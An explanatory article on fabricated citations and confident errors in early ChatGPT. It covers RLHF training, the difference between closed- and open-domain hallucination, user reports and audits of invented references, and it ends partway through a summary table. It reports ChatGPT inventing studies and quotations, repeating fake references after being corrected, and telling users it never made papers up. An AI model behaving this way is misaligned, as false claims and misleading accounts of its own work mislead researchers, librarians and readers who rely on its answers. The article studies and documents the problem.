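# Fabricated citations and confident errors in early ChatGPT, compared with laboratory measures of hallucination

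## How ChatGPT was trained and what OpenAI said about its errors

ChatGPT is a conversational program that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. It replies to users' questions and requests with text such as recipes, computer code or lists of scholarly references. One list of ten references included a 2016 article in the journal *Ophthalmology* with Daniel F. Martin, chair of the Cole Eye Institute, as a co-author. The journal and Dr Martin are real, but the article does not exist. Cleveland Clinic reported that a Dr Hua looked for it in PubMed and Google Scholar, two indexes of the scientific literature, and soon realised that ChatGPT had made it up.

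A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a work that does not exist, even if the authors or journal it names are real. It is one form of *hallucination*, the usual word for output that states as fact something false or unsupported by the source the model was given. A *confident error* is a false statement worded without any sign of doubt, such as a fabricated citation listed without comment. Dr Hua's case was not isolated. Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, prompted the program on topics from across economics and found that more than 30% of the citations from its GPT-3.5 version did not exist. Physicians had noticed the problem within three months of the launch, when Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023) discussed its implications for scientific writing in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*.

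ChatGPT's errors are puzzling because OpenAI had already used nearly the same training method on InstructGPT, a family of models that made up information less often than its predecessor, GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that, on tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

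### The training stages

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer gathers a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, and has the model predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After training on the whole collection, the model can continue almost any passage in a fitting way. It also learns grammar, style and many facts, because these help with prediction. But pretraining rewards likely text, and nothing in the process marks a sentence as true or false.

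It also does not teach a model to do what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt in French asking for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments about other characters. This is a sensible continuation, because writing assignments on the internet often appear in lists, but it is useless to someone who wanted a story. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate this problem, but they did not pick among the outputs. OpenAI's next three steps were meant to teach the model to do what users ask.

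The first of them is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further training on example answers written by people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and had them write good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors had written most of those prompts themselves, and the rest came from customers using an earlier version of the model. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text is now the contractor's answer. OpenAI selected the contractors on four criteria, none of which tested their ability to check facts: how well they flagged sensitive speech, how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers', how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge.

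Comparing answers is quicker than writing good ones, so Ouyang and colleagues next showed the contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked them to rank the answers from best to worst. They did this for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It was trained to give the winner in each pair a higher number than the loser.

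The reward model is therefore a stand-in for the contractors, and it inherits their limits. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on some contractors and tested them on others, the models picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, which is close to the best that could be expected. The score reflects how likely a rater is to approve of an answer, so truth affects it only as far as the raters noticed and cared about it. While the contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

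The last step gives the whole method its name, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The model receives a prompt with no example answer and writes an answer, which the reward model scores. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 different prompts for this step. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates, so Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. They also mixed in some of the original pretraining text, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

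All of this took far less computing than pretraining. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning 60, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is one day of work at a million billion operations a second). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, put fine-tuning at under 2% of the computing used for pretraining and concluded that it has a limited ability to teach new capabilities and mostly "unlocks" those that GPT-3 already had. If that is right, nearly everything an InstructGPT model could state about the world came from pretraining, and the human feedback mainly changed which of its possible answers it gave.

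### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. In January 2021, OpenAI began a trial of the first instruction-following version on the same service. OpenAI had used only example answers to train that version to follow instructions, and it used customers' prompts from the trial in later stages of training.

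On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for all API customers. According to Fortune (2022), customers could still choose the larger GPT-3, but reviewers and trial customers much preferred InstructGPT's responses. Fortune also noted that InstructGPT could still sometimes produce false information. The full research paper followed in March. According to a footnote in OpenAI's January post, the models on sale were updated versions of those in the paper, using the same human feedback data but a slightly different training method.

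OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after that post. OpenAI (2022) called it a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. OpenAI had built InstructGPT from GPT-3, but it built ChatGPT from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

For the SFT stage, human trainers wrote new dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with model suggestions to help them write the assistant's lines. OpenAI then converted the old InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed the two sets. For the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked chatbot messages at random, generated several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

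OpenAI did not publish the size of the new dataset, the number of trainers, the instructions they worked under, or a hallucination rate for ChatGPT. The closest measurements available outside the company were those for InstructGPT, a related model with a different base model and no dialogue training. It is reasonable to expect some similarity between the two because they shared much of their training method, but the 21% figure applies only to InstructGPT.

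The old comparison later became harder to repeat because OpenAI announced that it would stop offering several older models on 4 January 2024. These included the original full-size GPT-3 and its three instruction-following successors, text-davinci-001, -002 and -003.

### Closed-domain and open-domain hallucination

"Making things up" covers two different failures, which OpenAI defines separately in a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a March 2023 safety document on the successor to GPT-3.5.

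A *closed-domain hallucination* occurs when the user tells the model to rely on a given text and the model adds information that the text does not contain. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a news article and the summary includes a detail that the article never mentioned, that detail is a closed-domain hallucination. This is so even if the detail is true, because the test is whether the information is in the article. For the same reason, a faithful summary of an article full of errors contains no closed-domain hallucinations.

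An *open-domain hallucination* occurs when a model, given no source text, states something false about the world. The ChatGPT launch post includes an example. The prompt asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. Ouyang and colleagues had already listed accepting false premises as a known weakness of InstructGPT, and suspected that its training data contained too few prompts with such premises. The comparison suggests that OpenAI had worked on the problem in the meantime, but it is a single example that OpenAI chose to show progress.

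The article credited to Dr Martin is open-domain too, assuming that the request came without a set of papers to draw on. A rater can check a summary using only the source article. But to establish that a 2016 paper does not exist, somebody has to search for it, as Dr Hua did, and a title that sounds right gives no reason to start.

OpenAI asked the contractors who rated InstructGPT's truthfulness to watch for both invented details in tasks like summarising and clearly false claims about the world, such as a statement that Hillary Clinton had served time in prison. The prompts also included both closed-domain and open-domain tasks. OpenAI's examples include a closed-domain request to explain how hydrogen and helium differ "using the following facts" and the open-domain question of who built the Statue of Liberty. The 21% and 41% hallucination rates, however, cover only the closed-domain tasks.

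Closed-domain and open-domain hallucination rates are not interchangeable. In OpenAI's later internal evaluations, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. These results are weak evidence of the size of any gap in 2022, because the tests covered other models and OpenAI ran them itself. They do show that the company had come to treat the two as separate quantities, and that progress on one need not match progress on the other.

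### Two statements in the launch post

The post that introduced ChatGPT contains two statements about false output, a few paragraphs apart.

OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" when discussing what it had learned from releasing earlier models such as GPT-3 and Codex (a model for writing code). But the first limitation listed in the post is that ChatGPT sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI said this was challenging to fix and gave three reasons, all related to training.

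The two statements are compatible, because a model can produce far fewer falsehoods than its predecessor and still produce many. But the first statement is vague. OpenAI gave no figure for the improvement and named no test. It also did not distinguish between the two kinds of hallucination, so a reader could easily take "untruthful outputs" to include invented references, which the closed-domain figures did not cover.

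The second statement has held up better. "Plausible-sounding but incorrect" fairly describes a citation to a nonexistent article in a real journal, with a real specialist listed among its authors. OpenAI had already acknowledged the problem in January 2022, when it wrote that InstructGPT models made up facts less often than GPT-3 but still did so. Ouyang and colleagues listed making up facts among the simple mistakes that remained. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI called the release a research preview, asked users to report bad outputs, and said it was especially interested in harmful ones that could arise in ordinary, non-adversarial use. It later used data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to hallucinate less.

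OpenAI did not claim to have solved the problem, so the reports of invented references do not show that it made a false statement. They raise a more awkward question about measurement, because an improvement that halved a hallucination rate in the company's own tests was so hard to see once people started using the product.

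## What users and researchers reported between November 2022 and spring 2023

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within days of its release, and many of them posted its mistakes online. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had spent years devising tests to expose the limits of earlier language models. They wrote in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that people all over the internet were now running similar experiments, often more creative than their own. Other reports came from people who had simply asked ChatGPT for something to read and then tried to find it.

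Nearly all the errors that users and researchers described were open-domain hallucinations, because the users had supplied no text for ChatGPT to rely on. Some replies contained fabricated citations or credited real people with quotations or articles that were not theirs. Others contained false statements about the world or wrong answers to technical questions. A single reply often combined several of these errors.

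### Fabricated citations

In December 2022 a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked ChatGPT for references "that deal with the mathematical properties of lists" after finding little on Google. ChatGPT returned five titles, each with an author and a link. The first was "Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists" by Peter J. Cameron, with an address on Cambridge University Press's website.

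The user was pleased at first but found that none of the five works existed. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* (2022) reproduces the post, which explains how the user checked. Some of the named authors listed their publications on web pages, and the titles were not among them. The last link opened a real paper, but it was about "grain mixes for subgrade layers", a topic in civil engineering. The site hosting that paper used only the number in the address and ignored the title beside it, and the number in ChatGPT's link happened to be that paper's.

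Other replies mixed real works with invented ones. Hickman gave examples in *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist*, a blog post of 21 January 2023 that he wrote with one of the economists behind the later count of more than 30%. They asked ChatGPT to explain the research on measuring attitudes to risk. The answer sounded decent, but of the four references they discuss, only a 1993 paper by Busemeyer and Townsend seemed relevant. A paper by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler was real but dealt with something else. "Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large" was also real, although the economists had to point out that John Pratt wrote it, in 1964. The fourth reference credited Charlie Plott with "An Experimental Investigation of Competitive Market Behavior". Vernon Smith wrote a paper with almost that title ("Study" instead of "Investigation"), but it is not about measuring attitudes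 to risk.

A *citation error* is a wrong detail, such as the year or volume, in a reference to a real work. The Plott reference could count as a citation error if the reader assumes it means Smith's paper, or as a fabricated citation if the reader takes the author and title as given. The share of fabrications therefore depends partly on how whoever is counting classifies such references.

The same economists asked ChatGPT how the perishability of an asset affects price bubbles, and it cited two papers that did not exist. They pointed this out and asked why it had not kept to existing papers. The next reply contained an apology, a promise to use only existing papers, and two more papers that did not exist. Medical librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, reported in *ChatGPT and Fake Citations* that when they objected to a set of false citations, ChatGPT gave them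 the same ones again.

By contrast, when Hickman and his co-author made a broad request for a summary of behavioural economics, ChatGPT gave correct references to two of the field's best-known works, "Prospect Theory" and *Nudge*. But it invented a paper when David Smerdon, an economist at the University of Queensland, asked for the most cited economics paper of all time. According to the NZ Herald, ChatGPT named a 1969 article called "A Theory of Economic History", credited it to Douglass North and Robert Thomas, and said it had appeared in the *Journal of Economic History* and had over 30,000 citations. In a Twitter thread of 27 January, reproduced in New Savanna's *How Chatster conjured up fake citation* (2023), Smerdon pointed to a real book by North with a similar title, *Structure and Change in Economic History*.

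### Requests that librarians could not fill

Some users asked librarians for references that ChatGPT had given them. Amy Chatfield, a medical librarian at the University of Southern California, could not find any of the 35 sources that a researcher had asked her colleague to deliver. Each reference listed an author, a journal, a date and page numbers. One was "Loan-out corporations for entertainers and athletes: A closer look", supposedly from the *Journal of Legal Tax Research*.

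Hicks (2023), in *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, reported that Chatfield became suspicious partly because every title contained the term "loan-out corporation". She also noticed that many of the articles were dated 2018 or 2019, although the tax law that popularised the term took effect only in 2018 and academic articles usually take a year or more to appear. The librarians went back to the researcher, who said the list came from ChatGPT. Chatfield said it had tricked her "for a good 10 minutes".

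*AU professor warns*, an article in Aarhus University's newspaper Omnibus, reported that librarians at the Danish university had received at least three ChatGPT-related enquiries in a month, though the library kept no systematic count. One student had tried to borrow four articles and could not understand why the library rejected the order. The journal was real and available online, but the articles were not in it. Marianne Tind, a library manager, had expected students to paste such references into their bibliographies unread and was surprised that they were trying to find them.

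Jens-Bjørn Riis Andresen, who teaches anthropology at Aarhus, asked ChatGPT for references in his own field, Danish pottery of the Roman Iron Age, first in any language and then in Danish. He received five each time and recognised none of them. He first thought he had missed part of the literature, but when he searched for the articles, he found that they did not exist.

Librarians soon began warning readers. In March 2023, Duke University's library advised against asking ChatGPT for sources, and Chatfield ran a workshop for faculty on false citations that spring. A reference librarian at the Library of Virginia wrote about having to identify ChatGPT's text at work less than six months after its release. In April, the researcher Kate Crawford proposed the name "hallucitation" for false citations, and the software developer Willison (2023) shared it on his blog.

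### The parts of an invented reference

Hicks and her colleagues at *The Chronicle of Higher Education* asked ChatGPT for three academic articles on great white sharks and traced each part of the references it gave. All three references named real, peer-reviewed journals, and many of the listed authors were experts. Each had a volume, an issue, page numbers and a DOI, the permanent code publishers use to identify an article. The DOIs contained letters that matched the journals, such as "joa" for the *Journal of Anatomy*.

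The third reference was a 2019 article by L. J. Rasch, K. J. Martin and others, "Biomechanics of Shark Teeth: A Pathway to Tooth Regeneration?" The article did not seem to exist, but Liam Rasch and Kyle Martin are real co-authors who published an article in 2016 on a gene involved in regrowing sharks' teeth. The first reference, on shark aggression, also seemed to be invented, although the name of one listed author, C. G. Meyer, matches that of a researcher who has written about how sharks detect magnetic fields.

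In the second, stranger case, ChatGPT presented a real book as a journal article. Academic Press published "Great White Sharks: The Biology of *Carcharodon carcharias*" in 1998, but ChatGPT dated it 2008, credited it to two authors, including a real shark biologist who had not written it, and put "Academic Press" in front of the journal's name.

This explains why the references got past careful people. Readers often judge a reference by whether the author works on the subject and whether the journal is respectable, and an invented reference of this type passes both checks. Readers discover the fabrication only if they search for the exact title or open the journal issue in which the article should appear. DOIs and links offer little reassurance, since they can have the right form but lead nowhere or to an unrelated paper, as the Hacker News user discovered. Andresen's references even came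 with a short summary of each article.

Fabricated references can be easier to detect in a long list than individually. Chatfield noticed the repeated term and the impossible dates because she had 35 titles to compare.

Fabricated references have since appeared in published research. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a Canadian startup, had analyzed more than 4,000 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero said it had found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 papers, each of which had passed three or more reviewers. Some citations combined titles and author names from several real papers. In March 2026, Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) described a Springer journal article in which a hospital librarian had found many references to nonexistent works.

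Checking references has also become harder in one respect. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, points out that Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' bibliographies, so an invented reference, once published, can appear in the index that a careful reader would use to check it. A chatbot that searches the web can also treat pages that cite an invented work as proof that it exists.

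### Quotations and articles credited to real people

Newspapers received requests for articles they had never published. Chris Moran, head of editorial innovation at *The Guardian*, told Press Gazette that researchers and students had contacted the paper for help finding articles ChatGPT had cited. The headlines were believable, and the named journalists did cover those subjects. Staff searched the archive and the lists of deleted stories before concluding that the articles had never existed.

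The American broadcaster NPR also told listeners about a case of its own on 17 March 2023 (NPR, 2023). Someone had used ChatGPT to research woodworkers and had been given a story under the byline of an NPR reporter. Neither she nor anyone else had written it. In both cases, the newsroom was unusually well placed to check because it had a record of everything it had published. An ordinary reader who couldn't find the article might reasonably suppose that the site had removed it.

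An invented attribution can also misrepresent a person's views. Noahpinion's *Why does ChatGPT constantly lie?*, a post on an economics blog, examined a ChatGPT passage about wage boards, which set minimum pay by industry. The passage quoted the economist Arindrajit Dube and attributed a Bloomberg article to him. The quotation was invented, and Dube had never written an article for Bloomberg, though he had given it interviews. His actual position on wage boards was the opposite of the one in the passage, and he was unhappy when the blogger showed him the exchange. Perplexity AI, a rival service, invented even more facts when given the same prompt, so the fault was not unique to ChatGPT.

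Scholars could easily catch this kind of error when it concerned their own work. In *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023), a contributor to the academic blog Crooked Timber found that ChatGPT had credited him with publications he had never written. He also praised a short essay it had written on the medieval philosopher Ibn Tufayl. Another academic asked ChatGPT for an essay with quotations from a book on a reading list. His wife, Ruth Smalley, recalled in an online comment that one quotation sounded perfectly feasible, but they could not find it in the book. When they asked ChatGPT for the page number, it replied that it made up quotations and had no access to books.

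Moran mentioned a related problem, which is a closed-domain hallucination because the tools had a source text to work from. When journalists gave the new tools an article and asked for a word-for-word quotation from it, the tools still occasionally made one up.

### False statements about the world

In December 2022, Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, tested ChatGPT by asking it about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up. The answer was so specific, and the citations so plausible, that she checked whether the phenomenon might be real. NPR's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you* reported that the citations named well-known physicists but that the publications did not exist.

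Kubacka's question had a false premise, like OpenAI's example about Columbus, but this time ChatGPT did not correct it. Unlike in the Hacker News case, she was trying to provoke an error. Her test shows that ChatGPT could describe a nonexistent phenomenon in detail, but it is weaker evidence of how ChatGPT would answer an honest question.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant who had studied citations since graduate school, asked ChatGPT questions he could already answer. *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?* (Davis, 2023), published on 13 January, describes two exchanges. He first asked whether childhood vaccination causes autism, and judged the answer excellent. He then asked whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT replied that they could, and cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that it said had found 9% more citations for articles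 that people had tweeted about.

Davis knew this literature well and had never heard of the study. He spent 20 minutes searching the literature and the association's press releases, then contacted an editor at *Science*, the association's journal, who did not know of it either. He then asked ChatGPT for its source. The reply contained an apology for a mistake and a statement that no such AAAS study could be found. When he asked how the mistake had happened, the explanation given was a lack of information after 2021. As Davis noted, this does not explain where the study came from. Missing recent data might lead a model to give an outdated answer, but it would not account for the 9% figure or its attribution to the AAAS.

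Users could not always catch errors by asking ChatGPT about them. Natan Slifkin, a commenter under Davis's post, had asked about several papers that did not exist and got the reply that it never made papers up. Other commenters argued that the apology was just more generated text.

Readers could spot some false statements without research. In January 2023, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* quoted the claim that "it takes 9 women 1 month to make a baby". False statements about living people were more serious, and by April they had led to complaints of defamation. Willison's *Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up* cites these complaints as one reason for the growing attention to the problem.

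### Wrong technical answers

Programmers met the problem on a large scale within a week of the release. On Stack Overflow, volunteers answer programming questions and earn points for good answers. People began to paste in answers from ChatGPT, often without knowing enough to check them, and the moderators temporarily banned the practice. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, they complained that the answers were often incorrect but "typically look like they might be good".

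A Stack Overflow user could produce an answer with ChatGPT in seconds, but showing that it was wrong often required a close reading by someone who knew the subject. There were thousands of these answers, and according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, the moderators said that the volume had swamped the volunteers who maintain the site's quality. The ban covered all of ChatGPT's answers, including acceptable ones, because the volunteers could not keep up with sorting the good from the bad.

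Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about the limits of AI, asked ChatGPT some basic questions about information security. In *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, posted on AI as Normal Technology on 6 December 2022, they reported that most of the answers sounded plausible but were wrong. They did not say how many questions they had asked. They acknowledged that ChatGPT often gave excellent answers, but argued that the danger was that users could not tell right answers from wrong ones unless they already knew the subject. They were more optimistic about debugging, because a programmer can usually confirm an error once it has been pointed out.

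ChatGPT made mathematical errors that anyone could verify. Castedo Ellerman, another commenter on Davis's post, asked for the probability that two fair coins land on the same side, and ChatGPT answered 1/4. The correct answer is 1/2, because the coins match in two of the four equally likely outcomes. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a roundup of the launch week, described ChatGPT failing to multiply algebraic expressions. In February, NPR (2023) published a passage by ChatGPT on the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. The passage sounded authoritative but contained several errors, and the equation itself was wrong.

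### Why the reports do not give a rate

The reports show that the failure was real and easy to trigger. The Hacker News user, Andresen and the economists worked in different fields and made requests that any student might make. Several of them published the prompt and the output, and others could look up the references. The fabrications are therefore unlikely to have come from just a few unusual conversations.

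The examples users posted do not establish how often ChatGPT invented references, because a reader sees the failures people chose to post without knowing how many requests were made. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 of the first million users had asked for references. If ChatGPT had invented something in 1% of the replies, there would have been 1,000 bad replies to post. If it had done so in half of them, there would have been 50,000. Either number is enough to fill a Twitter feed, so a reader of the feed could not tell which rate was the true one.

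Larger collections of errors also couldn't show how common the errors were. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) sorted examples, mainly from Twitter, into ten categories, including reasoning, mathematics, coding, bias and factual errors. Borji called the choice of categories arbitrary, and none was specifically for fabricated citations. One entry was a riddle: when the speaker was six, his sister was half his age, so how old is she now that he is 70? ChatGPT answered 73 instead of 67. The archive was useful as a set of problems for testing later models, but Borji himself called for a standard set of questions.

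Marcus and Davis of New York University built a public database where anyone could submit an error, with a screenshot or the text as evidence. They left out correct answers because another site, ShareGPT, already collected examples of all kinds. They also conceded that not every entry was convincing. One example could prove little about what ChatGPT usually did, because its output varies randomly between attempts. In their experience, the question "What will be the gender of the first U.S. President?" had produced correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals.

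OpenAI was also changing the program while people were testing it. Borji found that the 30 January 2023 version could solve a puzzle about a trophy and a suitcase that an older version had failed. A tester who could not reproduce somebody's error might have received a different answer by chance or been using a different version.

The library requests, like the tweets, are a selected sample, although they look more systematic. A student who finds the article has no reason to ask a librarian for help. Chatfield's 35 failures out of 35 show that an entire list could be false, but they don't establish a failure rate of 100%, because the researcher may have obtained any real articles herself.

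Public reports can also understate ChatGPT's errors, because some go unnoticed. Davis recognised the false study because he knew the field, and the Crooked Timber contributor knew what he had published. A reader without such knowledge may never detect a plausible invention. Public reports leave out these undetected errors as well as correct answers, so it is unclear whether they make ChatGPT look worse than it was.

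The only figure in circulation was of little use. Axios reported that an unnamed expert said ChatGPT made things up 15% to 20% "of the time", but Axios did not explain whether this meant answers, sentences or references. These measures would give very different results, because a long answer can contain twenty true statements and one false one.

Favourable reports were no more systematic. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had compared ChatGPT to an eager intern "who sometimes lies to you". But in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's post, Mollick (2022) wrote that he had shown it to a law-firm partner, a fund operator, an educator and a game designer, who all immediately saw uses for it. In an undated tweet preserved on the link-sharing site upcarta, someone agreed that ChatGPT often made citations up, but added that it had memorised the details of millions of real papers and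 was better than a search engine for finding one that the user half remembered. A user who found a paper this way had little reason to post about it. Measuring the rate of fabricated citations would require choosing the prompts in advance and looking up every reference in the replies.

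## How often the references were invented

Researchers began counting invented references in early 2023, and their audits all follow roughly the same procedure. They choose a set of topics and ask ChatGPT to write something on each, with references. They then search for every reference and sort it into one of three classes: the work does not exist, the work exists but the reference gets some detail wrong, or the reference is correct. The fabrication rate is the number of nonexistent works divided by the number of references. The share of answers containing at least one invented reference is usually higher.

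### An audit step by step

Walters and Wilder (2023) ran one of the most careful early audits, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In the first week of April 2023, they gave both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 42 topics of the kind that American first-year students write about. These included the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. GPT-3.5 was free to use, while OpenAI had released GPT-4 to paying subscribers in March.

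They opened a new conversation for each topic and asked ChatGPT to act as an academic researcher and write about 2,000 words, citing at least five scholarly sources. ChatGPT always stopped early, so they typed "Please continue" until it had produced a bibliography, and they ignored anything after that. They collected 84 short papers with 636 references, 222 from GPT-3.5 and 414 from GPT-4. Twelve of the GPT-3.5 papers had fewer than the five references requested.

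Walters and Wilder then looked for each work in Google, Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues, publishers' websites and several other places. A failed search doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist, so they also checked the journal issue or volume in which each missing article should have appeared. They counted a work as real if they found one whose title and authors matched or nearly matched. If ChatGPT had put a real article in the wrong journal, they recorded a citation error. Under this rule, the reference that credited Charlie Plott with something like Vernon Smith's paper would probably count as a fabrication, because the author is wrong.

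By this standard, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error, such as a wrong author, date, journal or page number.

Of the references from GPT-3.5, the free version, 45% were real and 57% of those had no substantive error, so about 26% were both real and correct. For GPT-4, the subscribers' version, 82% were real and 76% of those had no substantive error, so about 62% were both. These shares are a little generous. Walters and Wilder did not count formatting slips as substantive errors, and although they found every cited work broadly relevant to its topic, a work can be relevant without supporting the sentence that cites it.

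Most of the errors in real references were in the numbers. GPT-3.5 got the volume, issue or pages wrong for 34% of the real articles and chapters it cited, but it got the title wrong for only 6% of real works. If only the page number is wrong, a reader can still find the article by searching for its title, but an invented article can't be found at all.

GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it cited, compared with 23% of the books, probably because well-known books appear more often in the training text. GPT-4 invented 18% of its articles and 8% of its books. This improvement did not come from citing more books, since articles made up 58% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's. Both versions invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, although GPT-3.5 cited only ten chapters and GPT-4 only 23.

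The invented references looked like the real ones. Both had the same kinds of formatting errors, and 98% of the invented articles named a real journal. GPT-3.5 attached links to 18% of its invented references but only 5% of its real ones, so a link was, if anything, a sign that the reference was invented. In one of the 84 papers, ChatGPT warned that the entries were samples "not meant to represent actual sources".

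### The other early audits

Most of the other auditors worked in medicine, where PubMed gives each article it indexes a number, the PMID, that anyone can look up. Alkaissi and McFarlane, whose article appeared in February 2023, asked ChatGPT to explain how homocystinuria, a rare metabolic disorder, weakens bones, and then to support the explanation with references. It gave five, but none of the titles existed, and all the PMIDs belonged to unrelated papers. The PMID for "Homocysteine and bone metabolism" belonged to a report on titanium staples in urological surgery. When they asked for more recent work, ChatGPT gave the same list with new years and different PMIDs, which were also wrong.

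Gravel, D’Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to fake it*, took 20 questions from articles that four leading medical journals had published at the end of 2022. In February 2023 they put the questions to GPT-3.5 and followed each answer with "Do you have references for this?" They planned to have experts rate the references' relevance, but they could not find any of the first six cited articles, so they checked whether the references existed instead. Of the 59 references they checked, up to three per answer, 41 (69%) did not exist.

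One of the questions was about haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, in intensive-care patients with delirium. ChatGPT cited an article whose title fitted the question, "Haloperidol in critically ill patients with delirium: a randomized, placebo-controlled trial", but no such article existed. Most of the invented references also had a year, volume and page range that made sense for the journal, but those pages contained an unrelated article.

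Gravel and colleagues also asked the researchers who wrote the 20 original articles to grade ChatGPT's answers, and 17 did. Their median grade was 60%, on a scale where 50% meant barely acceptable. They found major factual errors in five answers and minor ones in seven more. An expert could therefore find an answer passable even though most of its references were fake.

Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, found that 54 (47%) of the 115 references GPT-3.5 gave them did not exist, 53 (46%) existed but contained errors, and eight (7%) were entirely correct. They combined ten medical fields with three angles (prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities) to make 30 prompts, which they ran on 12 April 2023, and asked for a PMID with every reference. Two researchers independently searched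 for each reference.

For *ChatGPT and Bard exhibit spontaneous citation fabrication during psychiatry literature search*, McGowan, Gui and colleagues (2023) collected 35 references from ChatGPT in March 2023. According to Mount Sinai, the New York institution where most of the team worked, only two were accurate. Another 12 resembled real papers but had errors such as the wrong authors, journal or year. The other 21 mixed pieces of several real papers.

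The largest medical audit found a lower rate of invented references. In *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2023) asked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for recent references on 12 topics in kidney medicine. Of the 610 it gave, 31% did not exist and 7% were too incomplete to classify. The other 62% existed, but only 20% of all 610 were correct in every detail.

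Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023) reported the lowest rate in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, which checked 178 references in research proposals that ChatGPT had drafted. Walters and Wilder put the share of invented articles at 17%. At the other extreme, Day, a geographer at Okanagan College in Canada, concluded that ChatGPT's references were fake. Walters and Wilder give his result as 94% of 18 references. They also list two audits by other medical researchers. Wagner and Ertl-Wagner asked 88 questions about radiology, and Hueber and Kleyer worked on rheumatology.

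Two more counts come from narrow subjects. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, published in August 2023, tested ChatGPT on drugs for preventing migraine and found that 66% of its 115 references were not real publications. The researchers also included drugs with no role in treating migraine, and ChatGPT produced credible-looking studies of those too. Scimex's *ChatGPT is getting better at citing research* describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about learning health systems, which use data from routine care to improve that care. In that comparison, 98% of GPT-3.5's references were fake, against 20.6% of GPT-4's.

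The table lists these audits. "Fully correct" means the auditors found no error in the details they checked, and a dash means no comparable figure is available. Some auditors called the model "ChatGPT-3", although OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 model.

| Audit | Tested or published | Model as labelled | References | Did not exist | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkaissi and McFarlane | Published February 2023 | ChatGPT | 5 | 100% | 0% |
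| Gravel and colleagues | Tested February 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 59 | 69% | – |
| McGowan and colleagues | Tested March 2023 | ChatGPT | 35 | 60% to 94% | 6% |
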